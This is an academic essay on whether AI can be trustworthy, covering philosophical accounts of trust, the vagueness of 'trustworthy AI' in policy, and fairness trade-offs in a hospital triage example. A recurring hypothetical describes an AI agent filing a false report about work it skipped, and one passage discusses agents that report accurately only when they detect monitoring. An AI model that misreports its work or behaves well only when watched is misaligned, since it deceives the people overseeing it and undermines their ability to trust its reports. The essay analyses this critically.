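Most defenders of trustworthy AI accept that today's systems have no goodwill, and reject the first premise instead. Nguyen, in *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, argues that one kind of trust means no longer asking whether something will do its job. A climber can trust a rope in this way. Durán and Pozzi describe a similar account by Andrea Ferrario and colleagues, in which a physician first checks a medical AI's results and trusts it once she relies on it without monitoring. Durán and Pozzi object that people rely on many things without constantly monitoring them, so it is unclear what the word "trust" adds.

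Both accounts describe the hospital well. The nurse no longer double-checks flags, and the manager no longer opens the logs. But the false report got through because of the manager's unquestioning attitude. An account of trustworthiness has to explain when such an attitude is deserved.

Mona Simion and Christoph Kelp try to explain how a machine can be trustworthy by using the idea of a function. *Simion and Kelp on trustworthy AI* (Carter, 2023) sets out their account, on which to be trustworthy is to have a strong enough disposition to meet one's obligations. Things without minds can have obligations without making promises, because they have functions. A heart ought to pump blood, for example, and a heart that stops is malfunctioning. How strong the disposition must be depends on the context.

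An artefact can have both a design function, which is what its designer intended, and an etiological function, which is the useful thing that artefacts of its kind did in the past and that helps explain why they still exist. People still make knives, for example, because knives cut. When the two functions conflict, the etiological one usually takes priority. So if a developer designed triage software to ignore heart attacks, it would be untrustworthy even when it worked as designed, because hospitals keep buying such software to find urgent patients. The idea could also give the official lists the rationale they lack, since a property would belong on the list for a given system if the system needed it to do its job.

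Carter accepts that functions can generate obligations, but he doubts that the account works for much AI beyond the cancer detectors that Simion and Kelp use as their example. A cancer detector has what he calls a representational function, which is to get something right about the world. The function of YouTube's recommender system is instead to keep people watching, which brings in advertising revenue, and researchers have found that it recommends conspiracy videos out of proportion to what viewers search for. If every kind of function counts, the recommender is maximally trustworthy as long as people keep watching, a result Carter calls a non-starter.

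Simion and Kelp could say that only representational functions count. Their account would then correctly classify the recommender as untrustworthy. But it would also classify AlphaCode, a DeepMind system whose function is to write useful programs, and most other AI that way. Carter objects that this counts far too many systems as untrustworthy.

One way out is to ask whom the function serves. The recommender may deserve the trust of the advertisers who pay for people's attention, but not the trust of the viewers. This fits the idea that trust has three places, but it means that a system's function alone can't settle whether it is trustworthy. The triage system has the same problem. If hospitals keep buying it because it shortens queues, then shortening queues is part of its function, and a system that did this while missing heart attacks would be meeting at least some of its obligations.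 The problem is worse for the agent. If customers keep paying for agents because the reports are clear and pleasant to read, an agent that writes a clear, pleasant and false report has performed part of its function.

In *Keep Trusting*, Zanotti and colleagues (2023) accept the sceptics' view that trust between people requires goodwill and moral obligation, but deny that trust in AI must meet the same standard. In their view, the two kinds of trust are distinct, but both require reliability and something more, and both give the trustor some assurance in a situation of risk. For a person holding a ladder, the additional requirements include a moral obligation not to let the climber fall, while for an AI system they include fairness, transparency and respect for human autonomy.

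Zanotti and colleagues conclude that "reliable" is too narrow a word for what people want from AI. Their example is software that detects skin cancer, which can match or beat doctors in tests and still do markedly worse on dark skin. They also argue that the worry about responsibility applies to "reliability" as well. If engineers stretched the word to include ethics, they might come to treat ethics as something to settle in the design, and people's responsibility would again be overlooked.

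The skin cancer example is weaker than it looks, because a sceptic can describe the problem as unreliability for patients with dark skin. The same goes for a triage system that misses more heart attacks in women. Respect for autonomy is harder to redescribe as unreliability, since a hospital could force nurses to follow a perfectly accurate system. The agent's Monday report raises another difficulty, because it is false and the agent's own logs show it. The natural word for this is "dishonest", which belongs to trust between people, and "lack of transparency" hardly covers it. A separate concept of trust, made to suit software that classifies images, may be a poor fit for software that reports on its own work.

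### Choosing a concept, and keeping distrust

Viehoff (2023), in *Making Trust Safe for AI?*, treats the dispute as a practical choice about which concept of trust people would do best to use, rather than a question about what "trust" really means. A good concept should distinguish trust from reliance, help explain how people behave, fit feelings such as betrayal, and make sense of distrust. Viehoff thinks it would not matter much whether the concept covered machines, as long as everyone shared and understood it.

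In practice people use the word in different ways, often without noticing. Viehoff argues that, given this variation, the usual objections to a wide concept are not decisive, and that defenders of a narrow concept have overlooked how it limits people's ability to *distrust* machines. If the triage system cannot be trustworthy, it cannot be untrustworthy either, and a nurse who says "I don't trust this thing" is not making sense.

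A sceptic will say that a nurse who distrusts the triage system means either that the software is unreliable or that she distrusts the company behind it. One of these readings is usually adequate, but it leaves out part of what she means. Durán and Pozzi, following Hawley, note that distrust involves moral criticism, and a nurse who has never heard of the developer may still want to say that the software treats some patients wrongly.

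The translation is more awkward with the agent. If a tool gets 2 results in 100 wrong, its user still knows roughly how far to rely on it. But a false report about how the agent did its work casts doubt on all its earlier reports, including the ones the manager used to estimate its error rate. She has good reason to go back through months of Monday reports. People react the same way when they catch a colleague in a lie, and the ordinary word for this reaction is "distrust".

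*Healthy distrust in AI systems* (2025) also defends distrust. The engineers' notion of trust as justified reliance does not account for someone who agrees that a system works but objects to its purpose. The hospital's patients might feel that way about a triage system that accurately predicted which of them could pay.

### How far reliability can take us

Nearly everyone in the debate agrees that a trustworthy system must at least be reliable. Durán and Pozzi ask how anyone could know that a system is reliable, and compare two answers.

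The more popular approach is transparency, which means looking inside the system to see how it produces its results. Modern systems are too complex to inspect directly, so researchers use a second program to explain the first. But the second program could be wrong or biased, and checking it may take a third. Durán and Pozzi call this a regress, which ends only when people reach a program they can examine themselves or decide to trust one without checking it.

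Their alternative is computational reliabilism, which Durán developed with other colleagues. On this view, people can be justified in believing a system's results without knowing how it works inside, if the process behind them yields good results more often than not. Three kinds of evidence help show whether it does: the system's technical performance, how well it fits established scientific practice, and how well its results hold up when the relevant experts debate them. Durán and Pozzi illustrate the last with a BenevolentAI system that was used to identify baricitinib as a possible treatment for Covid-19. Other researchers warned that the drug could raise the risk of herpes infections in certain patients, and the team became more cautious about recommending it for those patients.

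Durán and Pozzi admit two weaknesses in their account. A system can count as reliable overall and still tell a patient with cancer that they are healthy, and it is unclear whether doctors may keep relying on it afterwards. And if only a few kinds of evidence are available, they can have too much influence on the verdict about a system's reliability.

The hospital can collect all three sorts of evidence for the triage system by measuring error rates, comparing the flags with medical knowledge, and letting clinicians argue about the hard cases. The agent is harder to assess because its tasks vary. Fifty successful Monday checks are evidence about how well it does that check, but weaker evidence about how well it will do whatever the manager asks for next. Part of that record also comes from the agent's own reports, so the hospital needs a way to check the work that doesn't rely on the agent.

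For Durán and Pozzi, even excellent evidence of this kind does not show that a system deserves trust. They mention a neural network that reportedly identified criminals from photographs of their faces with about 95% accuracy. A judge who sentenced people on that basis would violate their rights. The example is flawed, because success at sorting a set of photographs hardly shows that faces reveal crime. But even if they did, the judge would be acting wrongly, because having a particular face is not an offence. So reliable processes can justify reliance, but the "extra factor" that turns reliance into trust has to come from something else. Durán and Pozzi leave open whether AI can have it.

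### Trust in a network

Perhaps the extra factor comes from people. Durán and Pozzi describe two accounts on which it does. Philip Nickel holds that a physician trusts an AI system when she gives it authority over part of a decision and expects it to work as it should. On his account, the designers are morally obliged to make sure that it does. Margit Sutrop says outright that trust in AI is really trust in the individuals and institutions that develop and use it. Durán and Pozzi reply that a system that keeps learning may do things its developers could not foresee, so it is not obvious that a user's trust in the system is trust in them.

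In *On the Relationship Between Interpersonal Trust and Technological Reliability*, Caltagirone, Conover and colleagues (2026) start from a problem with the EU's AI Act. In law, an instrument cannot possess trust, but the language of trust has stuck. They extend the word to artefacts by analogy, and treat trustworthiness as a property of a network of relations in which people still play a fundamental part. The sceptics could accept nearly all of this, but they pose the question as if the trustee must be either the machine by itself or a person, and Caltagirone, Conover and colleagues reject that assumption.

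Ryan had already criticised an earlier network account. He argued that eBay users trust the company to deal with fraud but merely rely on its algorithms, and that including an algorithm in a network of people doesn't make it a trustee. His objection has less force against Caltagirone and colleagues, because they do not claim that the artefact is trustworthy on its own.

Their account fits the triage system, where safety depends on staffing and training as much as on the software. It fits the false report even better. The agent wrote something untrue, but the manager had stopped opening the logs and the hospital had assigned nobody else to check them, so the arrangement as a whole did not deserve trust. But judging the whole network can hide who or what was at fault.

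### AI agents and the second premise

Some philosophers reject the second premise and think AI already has a modest kind of agency. Durán and Pozzi discuss three such accounts. Georg Starke and colleagues appeal to Bruno Latour's example of the Berlin key, which people cannot take out of the lock until they have locked the door. The key helps make residents lock up, so it counts as an agent in a weak sense. Melvin Chen argues that AI systems derive a form of intentionality from the people who make them. Peter Lewis and Stephen Marsh think it is unjustified to reserve agency for humans. They link an AI system's capacity for betrayal to deception about its purposes.

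The Berlin key argument applies too widely. If a key has agency, so does the lock on the hospital's drug cupboard, yet nobody wonders whether the lock has betrayed them. Lewis and Marsh's idea is more useful for the Monday report because it focuses on whether a system misleads the people who depend on it.

On the other side, Carter wrote in 2023 that many human obligations depend on a psychology that we are "not yet ready to attribute to even our most impressive AI". Bryson, according to Freiman, argues that trust holds only between peers, and that AI systems are not our peers. Sutrop is sceptical about trust in AI built for specific tasks, but allows that people could trust a human-like AI directly. Donati takes a middle position on autonomous agents in *Trust, trustworthiness and the moral dimension in human-AI interactions narrative* (2025). She rejects both the view that all trust in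 them is misplaced and the attempt to apply theories of "genuine" trust to them.

Ryan and Al both limit their arguments to narrow AI, meaning systems for specific tasks. Ryan sets aside general AI, which could solve an unfamiliar problem without human help, as speculative. AI agents can now solve a wide range of unfamiliar problems without human help. They may not have every human ability, but they are not narrow in his sense, so neither argument covers them as it stands. One of Ryan's reasons is also out of date. He says an AI system's responses are pre-defined and programmed, and Johnny the chauffeur is excused on the same ground. But developers train the models behind today's agents on data, and often cannot predict what an agent will do.

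None of this shows that the second premise is false. The three qualities have to be taken separately.

The case for attributing goodwill to machines has hardly changed. An AI agent can write that it cares about patients, but its developers trained it on text by people who say such things, so the sentence is poor evidence that it does. Ryan requires conscious feeling, and nobody has an agreed way to test for that in a machine.

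Commitment is less clear. Before it starts, the agent may write "I will check all 1,900 records", and a human assistant who wrote that would have made a commitment. The human would remember the promise, and might lose the manager's respect or even the job for breaking it. The agent seems to lack both the memory and the stakes. It may start the next Monday with no record of the last one, though a developer could change that by adding a memory. Whether an agent could ever have anything to lose is a harder question. For now, the hospital and the developer must answer for the false report.

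Agents challenge the sceptics' view most strongly on responsiveness. Suppose the manager adds to her instructions, "A doctor will change the night rota because of this report, so I'm counting on you to say if you skip anything." If the agent then reads more of the records, or reports which ones it left out, she is less vulnerable, and on Al's account the purpose of trust is to reduce vulnerability. Al could object that the agent is responding to the sentence and not to her trust, since it would do the same if she didn't mean it. But a friend who believed her would also do the same, whether or not she meant it.

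A better objection is that a trustworthy friend needs no reminder and behaves the same whether or not anyone is watching. The hospital could test for this by giving the agent the same task with and without the extra line, and with and without signs that someone will read the logs. An agent that reports accurately only when there are signs of a check would be like Potter's employer, who behaves well for fear of the law.

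## Why the term stays vague

People who discuss trustworthy AI still often misunderstand one another, despite the lists from governments and the theories from philosophers. Critics' common complaint that the term is vague covers four different problems, and solving one does little to solve the others.

Suppose the hospital's board meets to decide whether its triage system is trustworthy. An engineer takes this as a question about error rates, and a lawyer takes it as a question about the supplier's honesty. The word is *ambiguous* because it has several senses, and they can fix this by saying which one they mean. Even if the board agrees to talk about error rates, nobody knows whether missing 3 urgent patients in 100 is good enough. The word is also *vague* because it has no clear threshold, so the board has to set one.

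Next, a manager hands out a list of twelve properties, from accuracy to energy use, but cannot explain why they belong together. Used this way, "trustworthy" is an *umbrella term*. The board could look for a common principle, shorten the list, or drop the word and discuss each property separately. Finally, a patients' representative accepts every figure but objects to the software sending medical records to an outside company, because she values privacy more than a shorter queue. The word is now *contested*. A definition won't help, because each side would choose the one that suits its values, so they will have to argue, bargain or vote.

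### Several meanings

Ambiguity is the easiest of the four to document. *Adaptable robots, ethics, and trust*, a qualitative study of people connected with robotics in Britain, distinguishes three uses of "trustworthy" that are often confused. People apply the word to technology that works well enough to deserve trust, to a morally responsible human operator, and to anything that makes users trust a system, such as a show of corporate goodwill. The third use concerns only perceived trustworthiness, which a supplier could achieve through advertising even if its software works badly.

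Some of the confusion comes from academic specialisation. Tropmann-Frick, Gille and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Trust in Responsible AI*, asked experts from four disciplines to explain trust in AI. The computer scientists divide it into properties they can measure, such as fairness and robustness. The sociologists draw on Niklas Luhmann, who saw trust as a way for people to act without knowing enough to be sure of the outcome. The philosophers would reserve trust for the people behind an AI system. The lawyers observe that trust is a guiding principle of the EU's AI Act, but that the term "trustworthiness" appears in its binding provisions only in the article that states the Act's purpose and in one on voluntary codes of conduct.

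Research within a single field also mixes up different trustees. *The Many Facets of Trust in AI* (2022) reviews research on fairness, accountability and transparency. Most of the fairness and transparency work is about trust in the technology, but some blends this with trust in organisations, or turns to trust in wider structures because organisations seem unlikely to reduce harm by themselves. In healthcare, *Between map and maze* found that 66 of 82 publications on trust in AI took no account of the socio-technical system around the software, which for the triage system would include staffing and training.

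The largest study of the vocabulary is *The Inigo Montoya Problem for Trustworthy AI* (Probasco, Toney and Curlee, 2023), from CSET, the research centre at Georgetown. The title refers to a character in *The Princess Bride* who tells another that he keeps misusing the word "inconceivable". The researchers searched the titles and abstracts of 2.3 million AI papers from 2010 to 2021 for 13 keywords, nearly all from NIST's framework. They left out "valid" and "accurate" because these words are too common in AI research to narrow the search. They found 322,209 matching papers, 14% of the total. For each keyword, they then read the titles and abstracts of the 50 most cited papers from 2021, 650 in all.

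The word "bias" had the most misleading results. In policy it usually means unfair discrimination, but nearly two-thirds of the 50 abstracts used it in a technical sense. Some were about "inductive bias", the assumptions that let a model generalise from examples, and others about "weights and biases", the adjustable numbers inside a neural network. The remaining third dealt with racial or gender bias or ways to address it. The report's summary contradicts this count by describing researchers as evenly split between the two senses. If the 50 papers were typical, which the report does not claim, an official who counted "bias" papers to measure research on discrimination would get about three times the true figure.

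Other keywords caused less serious problems. About a third of the "reliability" papers used AI to make something else more reliable, such as a tunnel-boring machine. Eight of the "security" papers mentioned security only in passing, as in "food security", and one of the "resilience" papers was about monitoring pigs. Amazon's definitions of "interpretability" and "explainability" are nearly the reverse of NIST's.

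These ambiguities mostly mislead people who count words without reading the papers, so they are weaker evidence of confusion than they seem. Anyone who opens the paper on pigs will see that it is not about resilient AI. For most of the keywords, researchers usually meant roughly what NIST means, even though they wrote before NIST published its framework.

### How much is enough

*Trust Issues* (Toney-Wails, Curlee and Probasco, 2024), by the same three researchers, combines the keyword study with a comparison of policies. They read ten documents from the five countries in CSET's comparison of national guidance, marked each passage about trustworthiness and noted how the countries explained their terms. They found "broad agreement" on how the countries use their six shared terms, with differences that governments could overcome.

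Many of the remaining gaps are about degree. Japan's guidance calls for explanations "case by case". The US order requires explanations for certain groups and for "others, as appropriate", and Australia tells organisations to consider the appropriate level of human oversight. All three leave someone else to decide how much explanation or oversight is enough. Toney-Wails and colleagues point out that broad wording may help a policy survive changes in technology but also makes things difficult for developers, because audiences differ in how well they understand AI.

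Canada has come closer to setting a threshold. Its directive on automated government decisions sorts systems into four levels by their effects, which are usually brief and reversible at the lowest level and usually permanent at the highest. Higher levels require more explanation, and at the lowest the government need not tell people that it is using AI. A triage system that misses a heart attack would be near the top of such a scale. The hospital would then know that it needed a strict maximum error rate, but it would still have to choose the rate.

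There are many research papers, but they help less with this than readers might expect. Probasco and colleagues found that claims about robustness were often relative, describing one method as more robust than another. A hospital could therefore buy the most robust triage system on the market and still not know whether it was robust enough.

Vagueness is probably the least serious of the four problems. The word "adult" is vague too, until a law sets the age at 18. People may argue for 16 or 21, but few conclude that adulthood is a meaningless idea. A board that has agreed on what to measure and has the authority to set a limit can resolve the vagueness quickly.

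### A name for everything good

The main evidence that trustworthiness has become an umbrella term comes from *Trust and trustworthiness in AI ethics* (2022), by the philosopher Karoline Reinhardt. She combined the samples from five earlier reviews of AI ethics guidelines, added further documents and removed duplicates, which left about 100 documents. She then recorded what the guidelines connected with trustworthiness, rather than starting with a definition of it.

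One review of AI guidelines found that they linked trust to transparency, safety, privacy, human oversight, respect for human rights, sustainable development and women's economic empowerment, among other principles. No principle was linked to trust in every guideline, and the review concludes that "trustworthiness" is turning into a name for whatever people consider good. A word that broad is of little use to a developer. The guidelines also differed on who was supposed to do the trusting. Some meant the general public, companies usually meant their customers, and few guidelines mentioned employees.

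Reinhardt cites 26 documents that link transparency to trust, 11 for safety and security, 8 for accountability and only 3 for reliability. Even transparency, the most common of these, therefore appears to be linked to trust in only about a quarter of the guidelines. These counts are stronger evidence of disagreement than the absence of a universal principle, because one guideline that mentions trust only in passing is enough to prevent unanimity among 100.

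Reinhardt's finding is compatible with CSET's list of six terms found in all five countries, because the two studies used different documents and different tests. CSET looked at a few official documents from the United States and four close allies, countries that all follow the OECD's recommendation on AI. Reinhardt also included documents from companies, research institutions and business associations. Her test was stricter too. CSET counted a term if a country used it substantially anywhere in its guidance, while Reinhardt asked whether the document linked it to trust. Guidance that discussed privacy substantially without linking it to trust would pass CSET's test but not Reinhardt's.

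The order is almost reversed in research papers. Toney-Wails and colleagues found "reliability" in 14,812 papers from 2021, about 54 times as many as the 276 that contained "accountability", although accountability is among the most frequent terms in the policy documents. The real difference in attention must be smaller, because researchers often call their results reliable without studying reliability, while a paper that mentions accountability is usually about it. Interest in accountability may also have grown since 2021. None of the 11 leading AI conferences that CSET examined mentioned it in their 2019 calls for papers, but six did in 2023.

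Researchers do not seem to study trustworthiness as a single subject. Only 12% of the 322,209 papers mention more than one of the keywords. The most common pair, reliability and robustness, appears in 4,500 papers, and the most common group of three, reliability, safety and security, appears in 286. Some papers may discuss other characteristics outside their abstracts, but a follow-up by CSET, which grouped papers by their citations, suggests a similar division. Reliability, safety and robustness were spread widely across AI research, while explainability, privacy and several others were concentrated in fewer groups, as specialist subjects usually are.

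The Open Knowledge Foundation, which campaigns for open data, objects to using one umbrella term for both technical and institutional work. Computer scientists might make a breakthrough in explaining how software reaches its results, but a working system of audits and complaints takes years of negotiation. The foundation fears that the institutional work will be treated as a minor item if both share a label. It adds that nobody talks about a "trustworthy plane". The aviation industry uses narrower words, such as "airworthiness", and people trust pilot training and official oversight.

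An umbrella term can be useful. "Airworthy" covers many things, from the engines to the wiring, and it works because they all serve safe flight and because a regulator decides which tests an aircraft must pass. "Trustworthy AI" has no such shared purpose to determine what it should cover. A hospital could choose one for its own triage system, such as getting urgent patients to a doctor in time without wronging anyone, and then drop any requirement that does not serve it. Finding one purpose for triage software, music recommendations and military drones would be much harder.

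### Four worldviews

Broniatowski, Joubin and colleagues (2026), in *The epistemologies of trust*, argue that a better definition would not end the disagreement over trustworthy AI, because people have different worldviews and with them different ideas of what it takes to know that something deserves trust. The paper, which grew out of discussions among the heads of research institutes at George Washington University, describes four such worldviews.

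In the *technocratic* worldview, trust is a matter of metrology, the science of measurement. Someone with this outlook would want to know the triage system's error rates on a standard test that other hospitals could repeat.

In the *relational* worldview, trust is a matter of agency and a social contract. *The Epistemologies of Trust* (2026), from Joubin's own faculty at the Elliott School, sets out her version. She argues that trust is a dynamic between users and AI applications, not a simple property of a machine, and that it grows as people take part in a shared process. At the hospital, this would mean asking whether nurses had any say in how the flags are used, and whether anyone listens when they report a bad one.

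The *critical* worldview considers trust in terms of power. A critic would ask who benefits when patients trust the system, and whether they can refuse it. In *Trust Issues*, an anthology that shares only its title with the Georgetown paper, Amrute, Caplan and colleagues (2025) similarly ask what trust does to institutions, bodies and knowledge, rather than whether a particular technology is trustworthy.

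Finally, in the *pragmatic* worldview, trust is "pedestrian verification", or ordinary checking. A senior nurse with this view might compare yesterday's flags with what happened to the patients, and keep using the system as long as it helped.

These worldviews are less opposed than they sound. A hospital could publish its error rates, consult its nurses, let patients opt out and check yesterday's flags, all in the same week. To that extent, the four groups are asking different questions, and the problem is again ambiguity. They truly disagree when one group considers another's evidence irrelevant. A technocrat may feel that catching 97 urgent patients in 100 is enough to show that a system is trustworthy. A critic may reply that patients who had no choice have been given no reason to trust anyone, even if the system catches 99.

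The list of four also comes from conversations at one American university, so it cannot show how common each view is, or whether there are others. *Beyond Abstract Compliance* (2026) argues that checklists, certificates and fairness metrics rest on assumptions about what trust is, and that the international debate has relied too heavily on individualistic ones. It draws instead on Ubuntu, a family of African philosophies in which people become who they are through their relationships with others. *Beyond the algorithm* makes a related criticism from a Confucian standpoint. The Confucian virtue of *xin*, usually translated as trustworthiness, belongs to human beings, so extending it to software looks odd. *Xin* has much to do with keeping one's word, but it also requires judgement about when a promise should be kept.

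These traditions are good evidence that the concept is contested, but weaker evidence about what people want from a particular product. For example, patients in Johannesburg and Boston may understand trust differently and still both want a triage system to detect a heart attack.

### The case for a loose word

Broniatowski and colleagues call trust a boundary object, meaning something that several communities share and work with while each understands it differently. They do not think that one worldview should prevail. The sociologist Susan Leigh Star and the philosopher James Griesemer introduced the idea of a boundary object in 1989, in a study of how scientists, amateur collectors and trappers had worked together at a natural history museum in Berkeley. Tropmann-Frick and colleagues similarly argue that a single definition of trust in AI would favour whichever discipline wrote it, while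 a shared but flexible concept lets the disciplines learn from one another.

A vague term can bring more people into a discussion. If a hospital calls a meeting about the "robustness" of its triage system, probably only the engineers will come. If it calls a meeting about whether the system is trustworthy, the nurses, the lawyer and the patients' representative may come too, and one of them may raise a problem that the engineers had missed.

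Reinhardt found that the guidelines rarely discuss conflicts among the values they list, as though AI could provide all of them at once. Her main example is transparency and privacy, which in her view nobody can have at the same time for the same thing. Suppose one supplier lets outside researchers study the patient records behind its triage system, and another keeps its records sealed. Both can quote the same guideline to call their products trustworthy. Reinhardt calls this cherry-picking and points out that users cannot tell which values a developer applied.

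Governments have partly acknowledged this problem. Canada, for example, promises to be "as open as we can" with code and training data while protecting personal information and national security. But even researchers who are optimistic about agreement consider this conflict hard to resolve. *The Inigo Montoya Problem for Trustworthy AI (International Version)* (Probasco and Curlee, 2023) sorts the differences among the five countries by how easily governments could resolve them, and places the balance between transparency and privacy among the larger differences.

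Reinhardt has the stronger argument here. The museum's staff and collectors shared specimens and standard methods for collecting and labelling them, so a trapper could supply what a zoologist needed even if they thought of the animal differently. The term "trustworthy AI" gives people nothing as concrete to share. The hospital could come closer by keeping a list of every urgent patient the system missed. The engineer could use it to calculate an error rate, the nurse could look for patterns, and the patients' representative could ask who the patients were.

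Tropmann-Frick and colleagues concede part of this. They warn that collaboration and governance suffer when people don't realise they mean different things, so their defence works only for groups that have noticed the differences. They also prefer the label "responsible AI", partly because "trustworthiness" suggests a property that someone could measure. But their account of responsible AI has six dimensions, including fairness, explainability, privacy and security, and so keeps most of the qualities listed under trustworthiness.

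Reinhardt mentions three possible ways to deal with the conflicts but doesn't choose among them. One is to cut the list of principles until few conflicts remain. But deleting privacy from the hospital's list won't make the patients' representative care about it any less.

Another approach is to rank the principles in strict order, so that a lower one counts only when the higher ones are tied. This is called lexical priority, because dictionaries sort words by first letter, then by second. It gives clear answers, but some are absurd. If safety ranked above privacy, the hospital would have to publish every patient's records to catch one more urgent case in a million. *Beyond the algorithm* combines priority with thresholds, which could avoid such results, but people would still have to agree on the order and the thresholds.

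The last option is to stop applying the term "trustworthiness" to AI. The hospital's board would then discuss error rates, privacy and complaints under their own names, which would remove the ambiguity but also the single term that covers them all. The board would still have to decide how much privacy to give up for a better detection rate. Bareis, in *The trustification of AI*, assigns such trade-offs to governance and also counts narratives and rhetoric as parts of trustworthy AI.

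The term may have stayed vague for so long because vagueness makes agreement easier. Nearly anyone can sign a guideline that includes both transparency and privacy, but some would refuse if it specified which should give way when the two conflict, and by how much.

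## Bias as part of trustworthiness

Bias is the clearest example of how a single item on the official lists can have several meanings and be politically disputed. NIST and the EU's expert group both list fairness. Although almost nobody argues for biased AI, people disagree about what bias is, how to measure it, and whether correcting it makes a system more or less accurate.

### Two senses of the word

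In statistics, bias is error that is consistently in the same direction. NIST's *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues, 2022) contrasts it with random error, which may distort any one result but balances out on average. A triage system that rates every patient as slightly too urgent is biased in this sense, even though it doesn't single anyone out.

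In law and in ordinary speech, bias usually means discrimination. US courts recognise two kinds. Disparate treatment means treating someone less favourably than similar people because of a protected characteristic, such as race or sex. Disparate impact means disproportionate harm to one group from a policy that looks neutral. Triage software that lowered the urgency score of anyone recorded as a woman would be engaging in disparate treatment. If it lowered the score of anyone without a family doctor, it could have a disparate impact on poorer patients from minority groups.

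A system can discriminate without being statistically biased. *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (Aljohani, Ho and colleagues, 2026) describes a well-known algorithm that helped decide which patients should get extra care. It used patients' past healthcare costs as a stand-in for how ill they were. Less money had been spent on Black patients' care, so they got lower scores than white patients who were no more ill. The algorithm may have predicted spending quite accurately, but it discriminated because it was designed to predict spending rather than illness.

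### Where bias comes from

Schwartz and colleagues sort bias by its source into three categories, all of which can occur without anyone being prejudiced. NIST later adopted these categories in its framework.

*Systemic* bias comes from institutional rules and habits that favour some social groups over others, even when everyone is following procedure. For example, a triage system trained on nurses' past urgency ratings would learn to underrate the urgency of women's chest pain if the nurses had tended to do so.

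*Computational and statistical* bias comes from the data and the methods, often because the sample does not represent the population. If the triage system were trained mainly on data from adults, it would probably make more errors when rating children.

*Human-cognitive* bias comes from the mental shortcuts people use to interpret information or fill in what is missing. For example, a nurse who sees no flag from the software may stop looking for signs of a heart attack. Schwartz and colleagues warn that people are mostly unaware of such biases and that awareness alone is not enough to control them. A human in charge may therefore fail to catch the software's mistakes.

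The categories overlap, and all three could contribute to a single missed heart attack. They are mainly useful for showing where a remedy might work. Better data, for example, will not help if the nurses have stopped checking. Schwartz and colleagues complain that most attempts to address AI bias focus on the computational category, such as how representative a dataset is, and overlook the other two.

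NIST adds that a system can still be unfair after its makers have reduced harmful bias. For example, its predictions might be roughly balanced across demographic groups while people with disabilities cannot use it. Suppose the hospital collects patients' symptoms on a touchscreen at the entrance. A blind patient may not be able to use the screen, so the system never rates her. Its error rates could be identical for every group, but they would not include her.

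### Why "fair" is not one property

Suppose the hospital wants the triage system to work equally well for older and younger patients. The hospital checks 1,000 of each. Half of the older patients turn out to need urgent care, but only a fifth of the younger ones do.

| | Older patients | Younger patients |
|---|---|---|
| **Urgent cases** | 500 | 200 |
| **Urgent cases the system flags** | 400 | 160 |
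| **Urgent cases it misses** | 100 | 40 |
| **False alarms** | 100 | 40 |
| **Share of urgent cases flagged** | 80% | 80% |
| **Share of flags that are correct** | 80% | 80% |
| **Share of non-urgent patients flagged** | 20% (100 of 500) | 5% (40 of 800) |

The system catches the same share of urgent cases among older and younger patients, and its flags are equally likely to be right for both groups. But among patients who do not need urgent care, older ones are four times as likely to be flagged.

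This does not come from careless programming. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives the general formula:

FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × (1 − FNR)

Here p is the share of the group that is urgent, and PPV (positive predictive value) is the share of flags that are correct. FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of urgent patients that the system misses, and FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of non-urgent patients that it flags. The system correctly flags p × (1 − FNR) of the whole group. Multiplying this by (1 − PPV) / PPV gives the share it flags wrongly, and dividing by 1 − p converts that to a share of the non-urgent patients, which is the FPR. The FPR is 1 × 0.25 × 0.8, or 20%, for the older patients and 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8, or 5%, for the younger ones.

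Only p differs between the two calculations. If two groups have the same PPV and FNR but different values of p, their false alarm rates must differ unless every flag is correct.

The hospital could make the false alarm rates equal only by giving up something else. If it accepted 160 false alarms among the younger patients, both groups would have a rate of 20%, but only half the flags for younger patients would be correct, and nurses would have good reason to take those flags less seriously. If instead it cut the older patients' rate to 5% and still kept 80% of flags correct, the system could flag only 100 of the 500 urgent older patients and would miss the other 400. Better software would reduce the problem but not remove it. If a system still caught 400 urgent older patients with only 25 false alarms, both groups would have a false alarm rate of 5%, but 94% of its flags for older patients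 would be correct, against 80% for younger patients.

In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved a related result for systems that give each person a probability instead of a flag. They set three conditions. A score of 70% should mean a 70% chance of being urgent in both groups, the average score for urgent cases should be the same in both groups, and so should the average for non-urgent cases. A system can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have the same share of urgent cases. Even coming close to all three requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal shares. The proof does not depend on the method of scoring, so it applies to nurses as well as software.

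Both papers grew out of a dispute about COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica reported that among defendants who did not reoffend, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white ones to get a high-risk rating. The company behind the tool replied that a high-risk rating was equally accurate for both groups. Chouldechova's analysis of the data, from one Florida county, supports both statements. In those data 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, so a tool with equally accurate high-risk ratings was bound to have unequal error rates.

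Mathematics alone cannot settle which measure should be equal. Chouldechova calls fairness "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one", and Kleinberg and colleagues decline to recommend a way of settling the conflict. The choice depends partly on what happens to people after an error. In court, a false alarm can mean a longer sentence for someone who would not have reoffended. In the emergency department, it means that someone sees a doctor sooner than necessary while others wait. A false-alarm rate of 20% for one group and 5% for another would seriously wrong the first group in court, but might favour it in the hospital. Many people would say that the hospital should care most about missed urgent cases, which can be fatal, and on that measure its system treats both groups equally. That is a moral judgement, and someone more concerned about the patients left waiting could reasonably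 disagree.

The result does not excuse a system that misses 40% of urgent cases in women and 20% in men, because the formula allows a developer to make those two rates equal. It also assumes that the number of urgent cases is correct. If past nurses' ratings decide who counts as urgent, and the nurses underrated the urgency of women's cases, every figure in the table could be wrong even though it looks fair.

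### Tests on language models

Hospitals have begun trying large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, for triage. A researcher can test such a model for bias by changing one detail about a patient, such as gender, and seeing whether the urgency rating changes. Unlike a comparison of real women with real men, this rules out the possibility that one group was sicker.

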